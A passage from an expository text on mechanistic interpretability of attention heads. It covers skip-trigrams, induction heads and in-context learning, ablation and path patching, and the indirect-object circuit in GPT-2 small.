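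Experiments that change attention in these models also need to check that the change took effect. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) moves attention in models such as GPT-2 and Llama 3.2, and verifies that 16 to 24 percent of it has shifted before looking for a change in behaviour. Without that check, unchanged behaviour could mean that the intervention had failed.

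### Importance of a word and function of a head

An attention map can misrepresent which words mattered to a prediction and still support a correct claim about what a head does. In the earlier example "The senator from Ohio resigned", a late head attends to "Ohio", but its map is misleading as a ranking of words because the useful information at that position came from "senator". Deleting "from Ohio" might hardly change what the model predicts next. It could still be correct that the head collects information about the subject from the position where an earlier head wrote it.

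Leave-one-out could not settle that claim, because deleting "senator" changes the input to every head. It measures the word's total effect through all routes in the model, while the claim is about only one. Similarly, the BERT head that Clark and colleagues found to link direct objects to their verbs does so whether or not those verbs matter to BERT's predictions.

A head's attention to an important word also doesn't show that the head passes on what makes the word important. If a head attends to "waste" and removing "waste" reverses a classifier's decision, the head might still copy only the fact that "waste" is a noun, while another head passes on the negative judgement.

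The dispute is relevant to claims that later layers use a head's output. If a model relies on one head to find the subject of a verb, moving that head's attention to other words should affect the model's choice of verb form. If the choice stays the same, that is evidence against the claim that the model relies on the head, at least for those sentences, though another head may have supplied the same information.

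## Reading weight matrices directly in small models

A head's four weight matrices are the same for every text, unlike its attention maps. Elhage and colleagues used this to read heads directly from the weights of very small models, which had one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. In a one-layer model of this kind, a head's output goes only to the unembedding, so the weights show where the head attends, what it moves and how that changes the prediction.

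### Two tables of tokens

In a one-layer model, every head reads a residual stream that still contains only the embedding of the token at that position, plus information about the position itself. Leaving position aside, we can write t_j for a list with a 1 at the entry for token j and zeros everywhere else, W_E for the matrix that embeds tokens and W_U for the unembedding. The whole model is then a sum:

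```
logits_i  = W_U W_E t_i  +  Σ_heads Σ_j a_ij (W_U W_OV W_E) t_j
score_ij  = t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) t_j / √d
```

The term W_U W_E t_i depends only on the current token, so it can only represent which tokens tend to follow it, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The two products in brackets are tables with one entry for every pair of tokens. The QK table gives the score with which a current token attends to an earlier one. The OV table gives how much attending to a token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token.

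These tables do not depend on a head's arbitrary internal coordinates, but entries of the QK table can be compared only if they share the same current token.

Suppose the text contains the word "keep" and the current token is "in". The QK table has a high entry for "in" attending to "keep", and in this text "keep" gets half of the attention. The OV table has an entry of +4 for "keep" and "mind", so the head adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the logit of "mind". The odds of "mind" relative to any token whose logit is unchanged rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. Elhage and colleagues call a three-token pattern like "keep … in mind" a *skip-trigram*, where any number of other tokens can come between the first two.

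"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" found many skip-trigrams by looking for the largest matrix entries. Most involved copying, where a head raises the probability of a token it attends to, but only if that token could plausibly follow the current one. Some depended on how the model splits text into tokens. For example, " Ralph" with a leading space is a single token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph".

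The model is still complex when its weights are read this way. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is known but too large for anyone to hold in their head. The token tables also omit position, and a few heads in these models attend mainly by position. Interpreting those heads requires multiplying W_QK by the position embeddings as well.

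### Skip-trigram bugs

A head determines where it attends separately from what it moves, so the model must make some errors. Suppose the same head also handles "keep … at bay", and "at" attends to "keep" as strongly as "in" does.

| Current token | Weight on "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 | +2 | +2 |
| at | 0.5 | +2 | +2 |

The head now raises "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but also "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The amount it adds is always the product of a weight that depends on the current token and an OV entry that does not, so any head that raises both correct phrases must also raise both wrong ones.

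The rest of the model can partly compensate for these errors. The direct term could make "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so in every text, including ones about boats. Two heads could handle the phrases separately, but that would use up a head that could have done something else. Elhage and colleagues think that accepting the errors is probably better for the model overall. They saw the errors often but did not measure how much the errors raise the loss.

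These bugs are good evidence that reading weights is useful. An attention map of "keep … in" would show only that "in" attends to "keep", and the model's preference for "keep in bay" would baffle anyone who saw only the output. With the weights, we can explain the error and predict others of the same kind.

### The eigenvalue test for copying

Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number to show whether a head copies, to avoid searching billions of table entries, so they used eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of a matrix M if Mv = λv, where the number λ is its eigenvalue. If M is the OV table and λ is positive, attending to the mixture of tokens that v represents raises the logits of that same mixture. The mixture might be all plural words, or one word with different capitalisation. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so a head whose eigenvalues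 are nearly all positive is probably copying. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model copied to a significant extent, and inspecting the tables gave the same result.

The test can fail because eigenvectors need not be at right angles to each other. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and this OV table:

| Attended token | Added to logit of A | Added to logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −3 |
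| B | +2 | −1 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to B makes A more likely and B less likely. The sum of the eigenvalues always equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here 4 − 1 = 3, so positive eigenvalues mean that tokens raise their own logits on average, but some can be exceptions. Elhage and colleagues say positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof.

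It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, some heads copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than individual tokens. This helps the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

### Composition between heads

With two layers, a head in the second layer can read what a head in the first layer wrote. Elhage and colleagues call this *composition* and distinguish three forms according to which of the later head's vectors uses the earlier output:

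- In *Q-composition* the query uses it, so the earlier head affects what the current position matches.
- In *K-composition* the key uses it, so the earlier head affects which positions match.
- In *V-composition* the value uses it, so the later head passes on information that the earlier head had already moved.

The route from "senator" through "Ohio" to "resigned" is V-composition. The two heads act as one *virtual attention head*, whose attention map is the product of their maps and whose OV circuit is the product of their OV circuits. Q- and K-composition change the later head's attention map, so they can't be described as a single new head in this way.

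The weights give an estimate of how strongly two heads compose. For K-composition, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the later head's QK matrix by the earlier head's OV matrix, measured the size of the product relative to the sizes of the two matrices, and subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In the two-layer model they studied, several second-layer heads composed through their keys with one first-layer head in particular, which attended mainly to the previous token.

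They checked separately whether they could ignore V-composition. They ran the model repeatedly with its attention maps frozen and removed all contributions that had passed through two heads. The loss hardly changed, although they expect these two-head paths, called virtual heads, to matter more in larger models.

Weight analysis is also vulnerable to calculation errors. A software bug produced wrong values in the original diagram of composition strengths. The later, corrected diagram still shows the strong link to the previous-token head, but it also shows more composition, including two second-layer heads that draw on a head attending to the last several tokens.

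### How an induction head works

The second-layer heads that compose with the previous-token head are induction heads. If we treat each word as one token and ignore the full stop, the model should predict "Dursley" after the text "Mr Dursley smiled. Mr".

1. In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and writes which token that was.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the current token, "Mr".
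3. Its keys read what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at each position describes the token *before* that position.
4. The query matches the key at "Dursley", because the token before it was "Mr", and "Dursley" receives most of the attention.
5. The OV circuit copies "Dursley", which raises its logit as the next token.

| Token | Written by the previous-token head | Matches the query "Mr"? |
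|---|---|---|
| Mr (first) | nothing | no |
| Dursley | the token before was "Mr" | yes |
| smiled | the token before was "Dursley" | no |
| Mr (second) | the token before was "smiled" | no |

The head does not attend to the first "Mr", although that token is identical to the current one. If nothing matches, the head attends to a sink at the first position.

If the previous-token head puts all its weight on the previous token, the part of the score responsible for the match is

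```
t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK^ind W_OV^prev W_E) t_{j−1} / √d
```

where "ind" and "prev" label the two heads. The subscript j − 1 appears because the score for attending to position j depends on the token before it. For the head to match identical tokens, the matrix in brackets needs large diagonal entries, so it should have mostly positive eigenvalues. The OV table should as well, because the head copies. Elhage and colleagues found that every induction head in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both.

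This might look circular, since they had picked out these heads partly for their strong K-composition, but they reply that strong composition doesn't imply positive eigenvalues. The bug complicates that reply a little, because the faulty measure turned out to be especially sensitive to the kind of matching that induction needs. The reply still holds, because the faulty measure was still a measure of size, which cannot distinguish positive eigenvalues from negative ones. The heads also behaved as predicted on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are no help.

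Work on an even simpler model supports this account. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) uses 19 numbers to describe the weights of a small model trained on a minimal task. Three of these numbers grew large during training, and together they form an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head formed slightly sooner.

The induction head is the strongest case for reading weights because they show why the head attends where it does. From the attention maps alone, a reader would probably notice that the second-layer head finds repeated text, but would have no reason to connect it with the first-layer head, whose map shows only attention to the previous token.

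A different mechanism can also produce the same map. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 has induction heads that use Q-composition. An earlier head attends from the second "Mr" to the first and copies its position. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one and matches "Dursley" by its place in the text. This requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has but the models trained for the paper lack.

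### Six lines of evidence about in-context learning

Language models predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because they have more context, an effect known as *in-context learning*. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, and hypothesized that induction heads produce most of it in transformers of every size.

Because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP layers, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (*prefix matching*) and must raise that token's logit (*copying*). The paper studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters and presented six arguments. The table gives its own ratings of how strongly each argument supports the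 claim that induction heads produce the *majority* of in-context learning.

| Argument | Kind of evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads form when in-context learning improves | Correlational | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| A change of architecture shifts both together | Interventional | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing induction heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Strong | Medium | No data |
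| Some induction heads also do more abstract tasks | Examples | – | – | Plausible |
| The weights explain how the heads work | Mechanistic | Weak | – | – |
| Large models resemble small ones | Analogy | – | – | Analogy |

In models with at least two layers, in-context learning rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of loss, in a short period early in training. Induction heads formed in the same period. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed little improvement. But both changes might have happened because the models learned to compose heads in general, which would enable other mechanisms too. The timing is also less precise for the large models, because Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots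 of their training.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" tests whether induction heads cause in-context learning by letting each head mix the key at a position with the key at the position before it. A head then doesn't need a previous-token head to supply the shifted key, so even one layer can form an induction head. With this change, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models, and earlier than usual in two-layer models. The experiment shows that a mechanism like induction is enough to produce the improvement, but larger models might also use other mechanisms.

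Removing heads from trained models gives the most direct evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, though removing one such head from a six-layer model increased it. Results for models with MLP layers are harder to interpret, since MLP and attention layers could produce in-context learning together. Olsson and colleagues had no such results for their large models, where the claim matters most.

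The examples from a 13-billion-parameter model include a head that attends to the matching word in a translated sentence, although it also meets the definition of an induction head. The weights support a logical argument that a head of this kind must help on repeated text, but they don't show how much of the total it accounts for. The final argument is that the training curves of large and small models look alike, but they could also look alike if large models had other composed heads that contribute more.

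Models with more than 16 layers also had a few heads that match prefixes but lower the logit of the token they attend to. These heads look like induction heads when judged by prefix matching, which uses only the attention map, but their OV circuits do the opposite of copying.

### Few-shot learning and other heads

"In-context learning" more often has a narrower meaning, learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues noted the difference and chose the loss-based measure because it is more general. Later work shows that this choice matters a great deal.

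Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose outputs encode the task that the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average output on examples with correct answers, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

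The top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score hardly overlapped, sharing no heads in seven models and 5 to 15 percent in the others. The scores were still correlated, with function-vector heads typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top induction heads could therefore also remove heads that encode the task. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the top function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

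On the loss-based measure, by contrast, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models above 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. The two studies therefore conflict much less than they seem to. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds the same division in three more models. Two of them, one that gains layers during training and one that reuses its layers, depend more on induction heads than the ordinary baseline does.

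Many function-vector heads began as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, and some heads lost their induction behaviour as they became function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested how much the later mechanism depends on induction. They trained a billion-parameter model while ignoring the loss on the 31.7 percent of the training text that an induction head could predict.

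By the end of training, the model was 66 percent less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random sequences, and it never showed the usual sudden improvement. It still learned tasks whose answer is not in the prompt, such as giving "Cairo" for "Egypt" after two other countries and their capitals. Over 34 tasks, it averaged 19.5 percent, compared with 20.6 for the ordinary model. When the examples never contained the correct answer, it scored 22.1 percent, compared with 15.1 for the ordinary model, so part of the ordinary model's score had come from copying.

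In a control experiment, training ignored the same number of tokens at random positions. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated random sequences with 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 13.3 percent for the model trained without copying and 93.7 percent for the ordinary one. The choice of tokens, not just their number, therefore suppressed copying. The experiment shows that a model can learn such tasks without the sudden formation of strong induction heads, but some weaker ones still formed, so it doesn't show that a model can learn them with none.

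Induction heads thus account for much of a model's gain from repeated text, but the evidence no longer supports treating them as the main mechanism of few-shot learning. The description of what an induction head does still holds, but the claim about how much of the model's behaviour depends on it was always less well supported.

### What stops the method in large models

MLP layers are the main obstacle to reading weights directly. Each applies a nonlinear function, so its effect can't be multiplied out into a fixed table as an attention head's can. Elhage and colleagues note that MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Because many heads read from or write to them, attention alone explains less than the remaining third. Even simple copying seems to involve MLPs. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), removing the top induction head significantly reduced a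 copying score in three of eight small models. Removing the MLP in the same layer had a comparable or larger effect.

One partial remedy is to correct the inputs to the tables. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) passes each token through the first MLP layer before applying a head's OV circuit, and reports better results than with the raw embedding. One head in its model mapped objects to their categories. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) lists this correction among the variants in use, along with one that applies the model's final normalisation. Such corrections still skip all the layers between the first MLP and the head. They also assume that internal vectors use the same directions as the output vocabulary, which *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) identifies as the main limitation of reading these vectors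 through the unembedding.

Normalisation and rotary embeddings also limit the method, because a single fixed table leaves out both the scaling factor and the distance between tokens.

The remaining problem is that later layers work with features that are not tokens. Olah's July 2025 note for Anthropic restates the earlier results in terms of features. For a feature X of the text, say(X) is a feature that makes the model produce X, and prev(X) is the feature that a previous-token head writes one position after X. A copying head maps X to say(X). An induction head has the same OV circuit as a copying head, and its QK circuit matches X in the query with prev(X) in the key. It can also match prev(X) in the query with a key two positions after X, which lets it compare longer stretches of text.

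The token tables worked in small models because the embeddings are close to a list of the simplest features X, and the unembeddings are close to a list of the corresponding say(X). The OV table of a copying head is therefore roughly diagonal, which gives it positive eigenvalues. In a large model, most features in the middle layers have no row or column in such a table, so a head that copies the feature "this text is sarcastic" could have a token table that looks like noise.

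Recent work tries to find the parts of the weights without assuming that they correspond to tokens or heads. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split each weight matrix of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into a sum of simple matrices. Training favours splits in which only a few pieces matter for any given text. The rest can be removed in any combination, even the most damaging one, without changing the output much. In one attention layer, they found a query piece and a key piece that together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". The pieces usually span several heads. They also rewrote by hand part of the computation the model uses to predict emotions, and the edit had the results they expected. Such an edit is a demanding test of an interpretation, but the model is tiny by current standards.

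## Switching heads off and swapping their inputs

In larger models, researchers usually change activations rather than weights. They run the model, alter one head's output or one of its inputs, and measure how the prediction changes. This tests whether later layers use the head's output.

Much of what is known about these methods comes from one small task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John" as the next word. Researchers usually measure this gap by the *logit difference*, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averages 3.56 on prompts of this kind, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

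### Three ways to remove a head

Ablation replaces the head's output with something else, and the choice of replacement affects the result. Suppose a head writes two numbers at the last word of the prompt. The first is always 5. The second is +2 if the answer is "Mary" and −2 if it is "John", and it adds directly to the logit difference.

| Ablation | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +2 |
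| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, over prompts with either answer | 5 | 0 |
| Resample, from a prompt whose answer is "John" | 5 | −2 |

Zero ablation removes the information about the name, but also the constant 5. If later layers rely on that constant, the prediction may get worse for reasons unrelated to names. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, suspect that this is why zero ablation gave them noisy results. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only what varies. Resample ablation uses a value that the head really produces, but it also pushes the prediction towards "John", so it lowers the logit difference by 4, compared with 2 for mean ablation of the same head.

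The mean also depends on which texts are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three different names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". If they had averaged over prompts in which one name occurs twice, the mean would still have contained the information that a name is repeated, without which the model can't find the answer. They also used only prompts with the same sentence template, so that each position kept its grammatical role.

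### Patching one activation, then one path

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second prompt. Suppose the second prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", whose answer is "John". The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the second prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the first prompt, but replace one head's output at one position with the saved value.
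3. Let all later layers compute as usual, and record the logit difference.
4. Repeat for every head and position of interest.

If the logit difference is 3.5 without the patch and 1.5 with it, the head carries something that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer. The experiment can't detect heads that do the same thing on both prompts, however important they are. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that distinguish the two people, but not the ones that make the model answer with a country.

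The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. *Noising* copies an activation from the altered prompt into the original one to test whether the original activation was necessary for the answer. *Denoising* copies an activation from the original prompt into the altered one to test whether it is sufficient to restore the answer.

Heimersheim and Nanda show how noising and denoising can disagree, using an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination. The altered prompt is two random words. Noising the head destroys the prediction because the neuron no longer receives "Nobel", but denoising the head doesn't restore it because the neuron still lacks "Peace". Someone who ran only the denoising experiment would miss a head that the prediction completely depends on.

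If two heads can each supply the answer alone, the results are reversed. Noising just one has no effect because the other still works, but denoising just one restores the answer.

Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, through every later component. *Path patching*, which Wang and colleagues introduced, measures the effect along one route. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an early head affects the answer through the query of a particular later head:

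1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run the first prompt again with every head's output fixed at its saved value from that prompt, except for the early head, whose output comes from the second prompt. The MLP layers recompute as usual.
3. Save the query that the later head computes in this run. No other head can have passed on the change.
4. Run the first prompt once more, give the later head the saved query, and let everything after it compute normally.

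The resulting change in the logit difference is the effect of that route. Wang and colleagues averaged this change over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

### Query, key, value and map

A researcher can test different parts of an interpretation by patching a head's inputs separately. For example, the interpretation might be that a late head attends from the last word to "Mary" because "John" is repeated, and copies "Mary" into the prediction.

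| Patched | Held fixed | Claim under test |
|---|---|---|
| Query at the last word | Keys and values | Information that has reached the last word steers the head to "Mary" |
| Key at "Mary" | Query and values | Something stored at "Mary" makes the head attend there |
| Value at "Mary" | Attention map | The head passes on the name, and the answer depends on it |
| Attention map | Values | The answer depends on where the head attends, whatever the cause |

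If patching the value changes the answer, we have correctly inferred that the head moves something important from "Mary", but we could still be wrong about why it attends there. If patching the map changes the answer but patching the query does not, the keys must be involved.

These tests also depend on the pair of prompts. The two prompts about Mary and John are identical up to the second clause, and GPT-2 attends only backwards, so the keys and values at the first "Mary" are the same in both and patching them has no effect. To test that value, the researcher needs a prompt that differs earlier, such as one that begins "When Alice and John".

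### How GPT-2 small picks the name

*Interpretability in the Wild* used these methods to explain a whole behaviour, *indirect object identification*. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3 percent of the time.

They worked backwards from the prediction. At each stage, they used path patching to find which of the model's 144 heads mattered, used the attention maps to form hypotheses about what those heads did, and tested the hypotheses with further experiments.

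Only a few late heads directly affected the logit difference. Three of them, which Wang and colleagues call *name movers*, raised it. From the last word, these heads gave the right name an average attention weight of 0.59, which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. Two experiments supported this. The more a head attended to a name, the more its output raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. Wang and colleagues also passed vectors for many names through each name mover's OV circuit and the unembedding. The name was among the five most likely tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

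Two other heads attend to names in the same way but lower the logits of the names they attend to. These *negative name movers* make the right answer less likely, a behaviour that researchers later studied as copy suppression. Someone with only the attention maps would have given all five heads the same label.

Wang and colleagues next investigated why name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". By path patching into the name movers' queries, they identified four heads in layers 7 and 8 that attend from the last word to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. These heads suppress "John", although their attention maps look like those of heads that promote it. When all four were patched, the name movers shifted their attention towards the first "John". Wang and colleagues named the four *S-inhibition heads*, where S stands for the subject.

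The S-inhibition heads could direct the name movers away from a certain name or a certain position. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered prompts. Replacing the names with random ones in the same arrangement changes the name but keeps the position. Swapping the first two names keeps the repeated name but reverses the position. The table gives the average logit difference.

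| Name signal | Correct position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal lowers the logit difference by 4.4 to 4.9, whereas reversing the name signal lowers it by only about 2.

The S-inhibition heads don't attend to the first "John" themselves, so they must get its position from elsewhere. Path patching into their values identified two kinds of heads that operate at the second "John". Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", with the help of previous-token heads. Patching the position signal in these heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names without changing their positions had less than 8 percent of that effect.

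Induction heads have a surprising role in this task. They behave as expected on repeated random tokens, but here the model uses their output as a pointer to an earlier name, not as a prediction that "went" comes next. The label "induction head" correctly describes where these heads attend but is misleading about how the model uses them.

The full circuit has 26 heads:

| Class | Heads | Attends from → to | Role in this task |
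|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" → first "John" | Records at "went" that "John" came before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | Second "John" → first "John" | Signals that the name is repeated, and where |
| Induction | 4 | Second "John" → "went" | Sends the same kind of signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Last word → second "John" | Steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Last word → "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
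| Negative name mover | 2 | Last word → "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Varies | Helps to replace name movers after their removal |

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by removing all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, though they had expected the model to fail. Other heads now raised the logit difference more than before, and one negative name mover began to raise it too. Of the eight heads they chose to call backups, four already behaved much like name movers before the removal. The other four behaved differently. For example, two attended equally to both names and copied both.

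### How complete the circuit is

The 26 heads achieved 87 percent of the full model's logit difference when everything outside the circuit except the MLP layers and embeddings was mean-ablated. This is good evidence that they can do most of the task, but it doesn't show that the model uses only them. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, but such a match can be accidental, because the effects of leaving out helpful and harmful heads can cancel out.

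A harder test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, performance should drop equally in both. Removing random sets of heads, or one whole class at a time, gave similar results in both. But when Wang and colleagues searched for sets that would expose a difference, they found some that left the circuit's logit difference and the model's up to 3.09 apart, which is 87 percent of the original value. In those cases, something outside the circuit could evidently still do the task.

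Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating the right name too should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. Inserting a sentence about John instead gave a rate of 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. They concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" in these prompts, which their account does not cover.

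### Before or after "and"

Wang and colleagues did not know exactly what the position signal contained, but they expected it to represent mainly the distance between the two occurrences of the repeated name. Patching in S-inhibition outputs from prompts with a longer beginning supported this, leaving the logit difference at 3.57. The result rules out a signal for absolute position, but the signal could still represent something other than distance that a longer beginning leaves unchanged.

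Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) found a different answer in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*. They split the output of layer 5, which contains induction heads, into features and removed the features one at a time. Removing any of three features noticeably lowered the logit difference. All three were active on a repeated name, but they differed in whether the name first appeared before or after "and". If "John" were repeated after "When Mary and John went to the store", the relevant feature would be the one for a repeated name that first appeared after "and".

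Since the sparse autoencoder might have been misleading, Kissane and colleagues tested the idea without it. At the second occurrence of the name, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 with outputs from altered prompts. In the table, 100 percent is the normal logit difference and 0 percent is the difference after setting those attention outputs to zero.

| Altered prompts | Logit difference preserved |
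|---|---|
| New names, extra text at the beginning and extra text between the occurrences, but the same order around "and" | 93% |
| "and" replaced by "alongside", nothing else changed | 43% |

The first row is strong evidence against distance, because the extra text changed the distance but barely affected the model. The second is evidence against the simpler explanation that the signal means "this was the second name in the sentence", because replacing "and" does not change the order of the names. Kissane and colleagues concluded that the position signal depends only on which side of "and" the name was on. This is slightly too strong, because if it were true and "alongside" gave no such signal, we would expect less than 43 percent to remain. The model may treat "alongside" partly like "and", or the outputs may contain other useful information.

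Most of Wang and colleagues' original reading survives the revision, including the route they proposed. At the second occurrence of the name, induction and duplicate-token heads write a signal that is not just the name itself. S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the last word, where it steers the name movers' queries away from the first occurrence. The revision changes the account of what the signal contains, which is now the earlier name's place in the phrase "Mary and John" rather than the distance to that name.

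Path patching could show the route but not what information was sent along it, because every prompt that reversed the position also reversed the order of the names around "and". An attention map would not have shown this either, since an induction head attends from the second "John" to the word after the first "John", whichever side of "and" the first "John" is on.

### Pruning and self-repair

Backup heads are an example of a wider pattern, which is that transformers often perform almost as well without some of their heads. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* reviews two 2019 studies of how many heads transformers need. Michel and colleagues set BERT's heads to zero one at a time and found that most contributed little to its performance. Voita and colleagues attached a trainable switch to each head in a translation model and added a penalty for using more heads.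 They removed 79 percent of the heads while keeping the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, within 0.15 points of the original. The review's details need some caution. For example, it describes head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 as suppressing the right name, whereas Wang and colleagues identified it as a name mover.

Removing heads from a finished model tests how much that model depends on them. If training continues during pruning, the remaining heads can learn to do the work of the removed ones. A small drop in performance then shows that the task needs few heads, but it does not show that the original model used few. The experiments that retrained text classifiers with uniform attention have the same ambiguity.

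A trained model can also compensate for a removed part without further training. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from language models while the models recalled facts, and found that another layer often made up for part of the lost effect. Each removal affected only a small number of later layers. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues also found compensation in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

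Heimersheim and Nanda put the compensation in that study at about 70 percent, so removing a component that adds 2 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6. They point out that the remaining 30 percent is usually still large enough to see. The remaining effect can be much smaller, though, since removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 percent.

Some repair needs no backup component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of this repair to the last normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream before the unembedding. Suppose the stream has a length of 10, and the heads together give a logit difference of 3, of which one head supplies 1. If removing that head shortens the stream to 9, normalisation scales up the remaining 2 by a factor of 10/9, to about 2.2. The measured loss is then about 0.8 rather than 1, even though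 no other head has changed its output.

### Why a null result does not show that a head is idle

These findings make it hard to draw conclusions from an ablation that has no effect. The head may have been performing the function until it was removed, and then another head took over. Or two heads may have been performing the same function, with either one sufficient by itself. The same can happen with other parts of the model. In GPT-2 small, removing any one MLP layer after the first had little effect on the model's choice between names, but removing all of those layers together lowered the average logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name.

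Opposite effects on different prompts can cancel when averaged, as they can in averaged attention maps, and a head that did nothing on these prompts may be essential on others.

Further experiments can help distinguish these cases. Path patching from the head straight to the logits measures its direct contribution while the other heads are held fixed, so they can't compensate. Ablating a group of heads can reveal a function that several heads share, although 26 heads already form about 67 million groups. Denoising can find a head that would be sufficient on its own. If none of these experiments shows an effect across a wide range of prompts, the claim that the head is idle becomes much more credible.

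When removing a head makes the answer worse, the head may have supplied the answer, or its removal may have disturbed the model more generally. Comparing the effect with those of other heads and on other tasks helps distinguish these explanations. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes a 2025 study in which Basile and colleagues suppressed 32 heads linked to toxic language. The share of toxic output fell by 34 to 51 percent, far more than when they suppressed random heads. In the same study, removing heads linked to countries made answers to geography questions worse but left other categories intact.

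### Unnatural activations and the choice of prompt

An intervention can put a model into a state that no text would produce, and zero ablation is the clearest example. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, uses noising between a preferred and a rejected answer by default and recommends zero ablation only when there is no such pair. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer patching between real prompts, partly because it tends to keep activations closer to normal.

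Patching reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a head's output comes from a prompt about Alice and the rest of the model is processing a prompt about Mary, the model may never have encountered that combination, even though each activation is normal in its own context.

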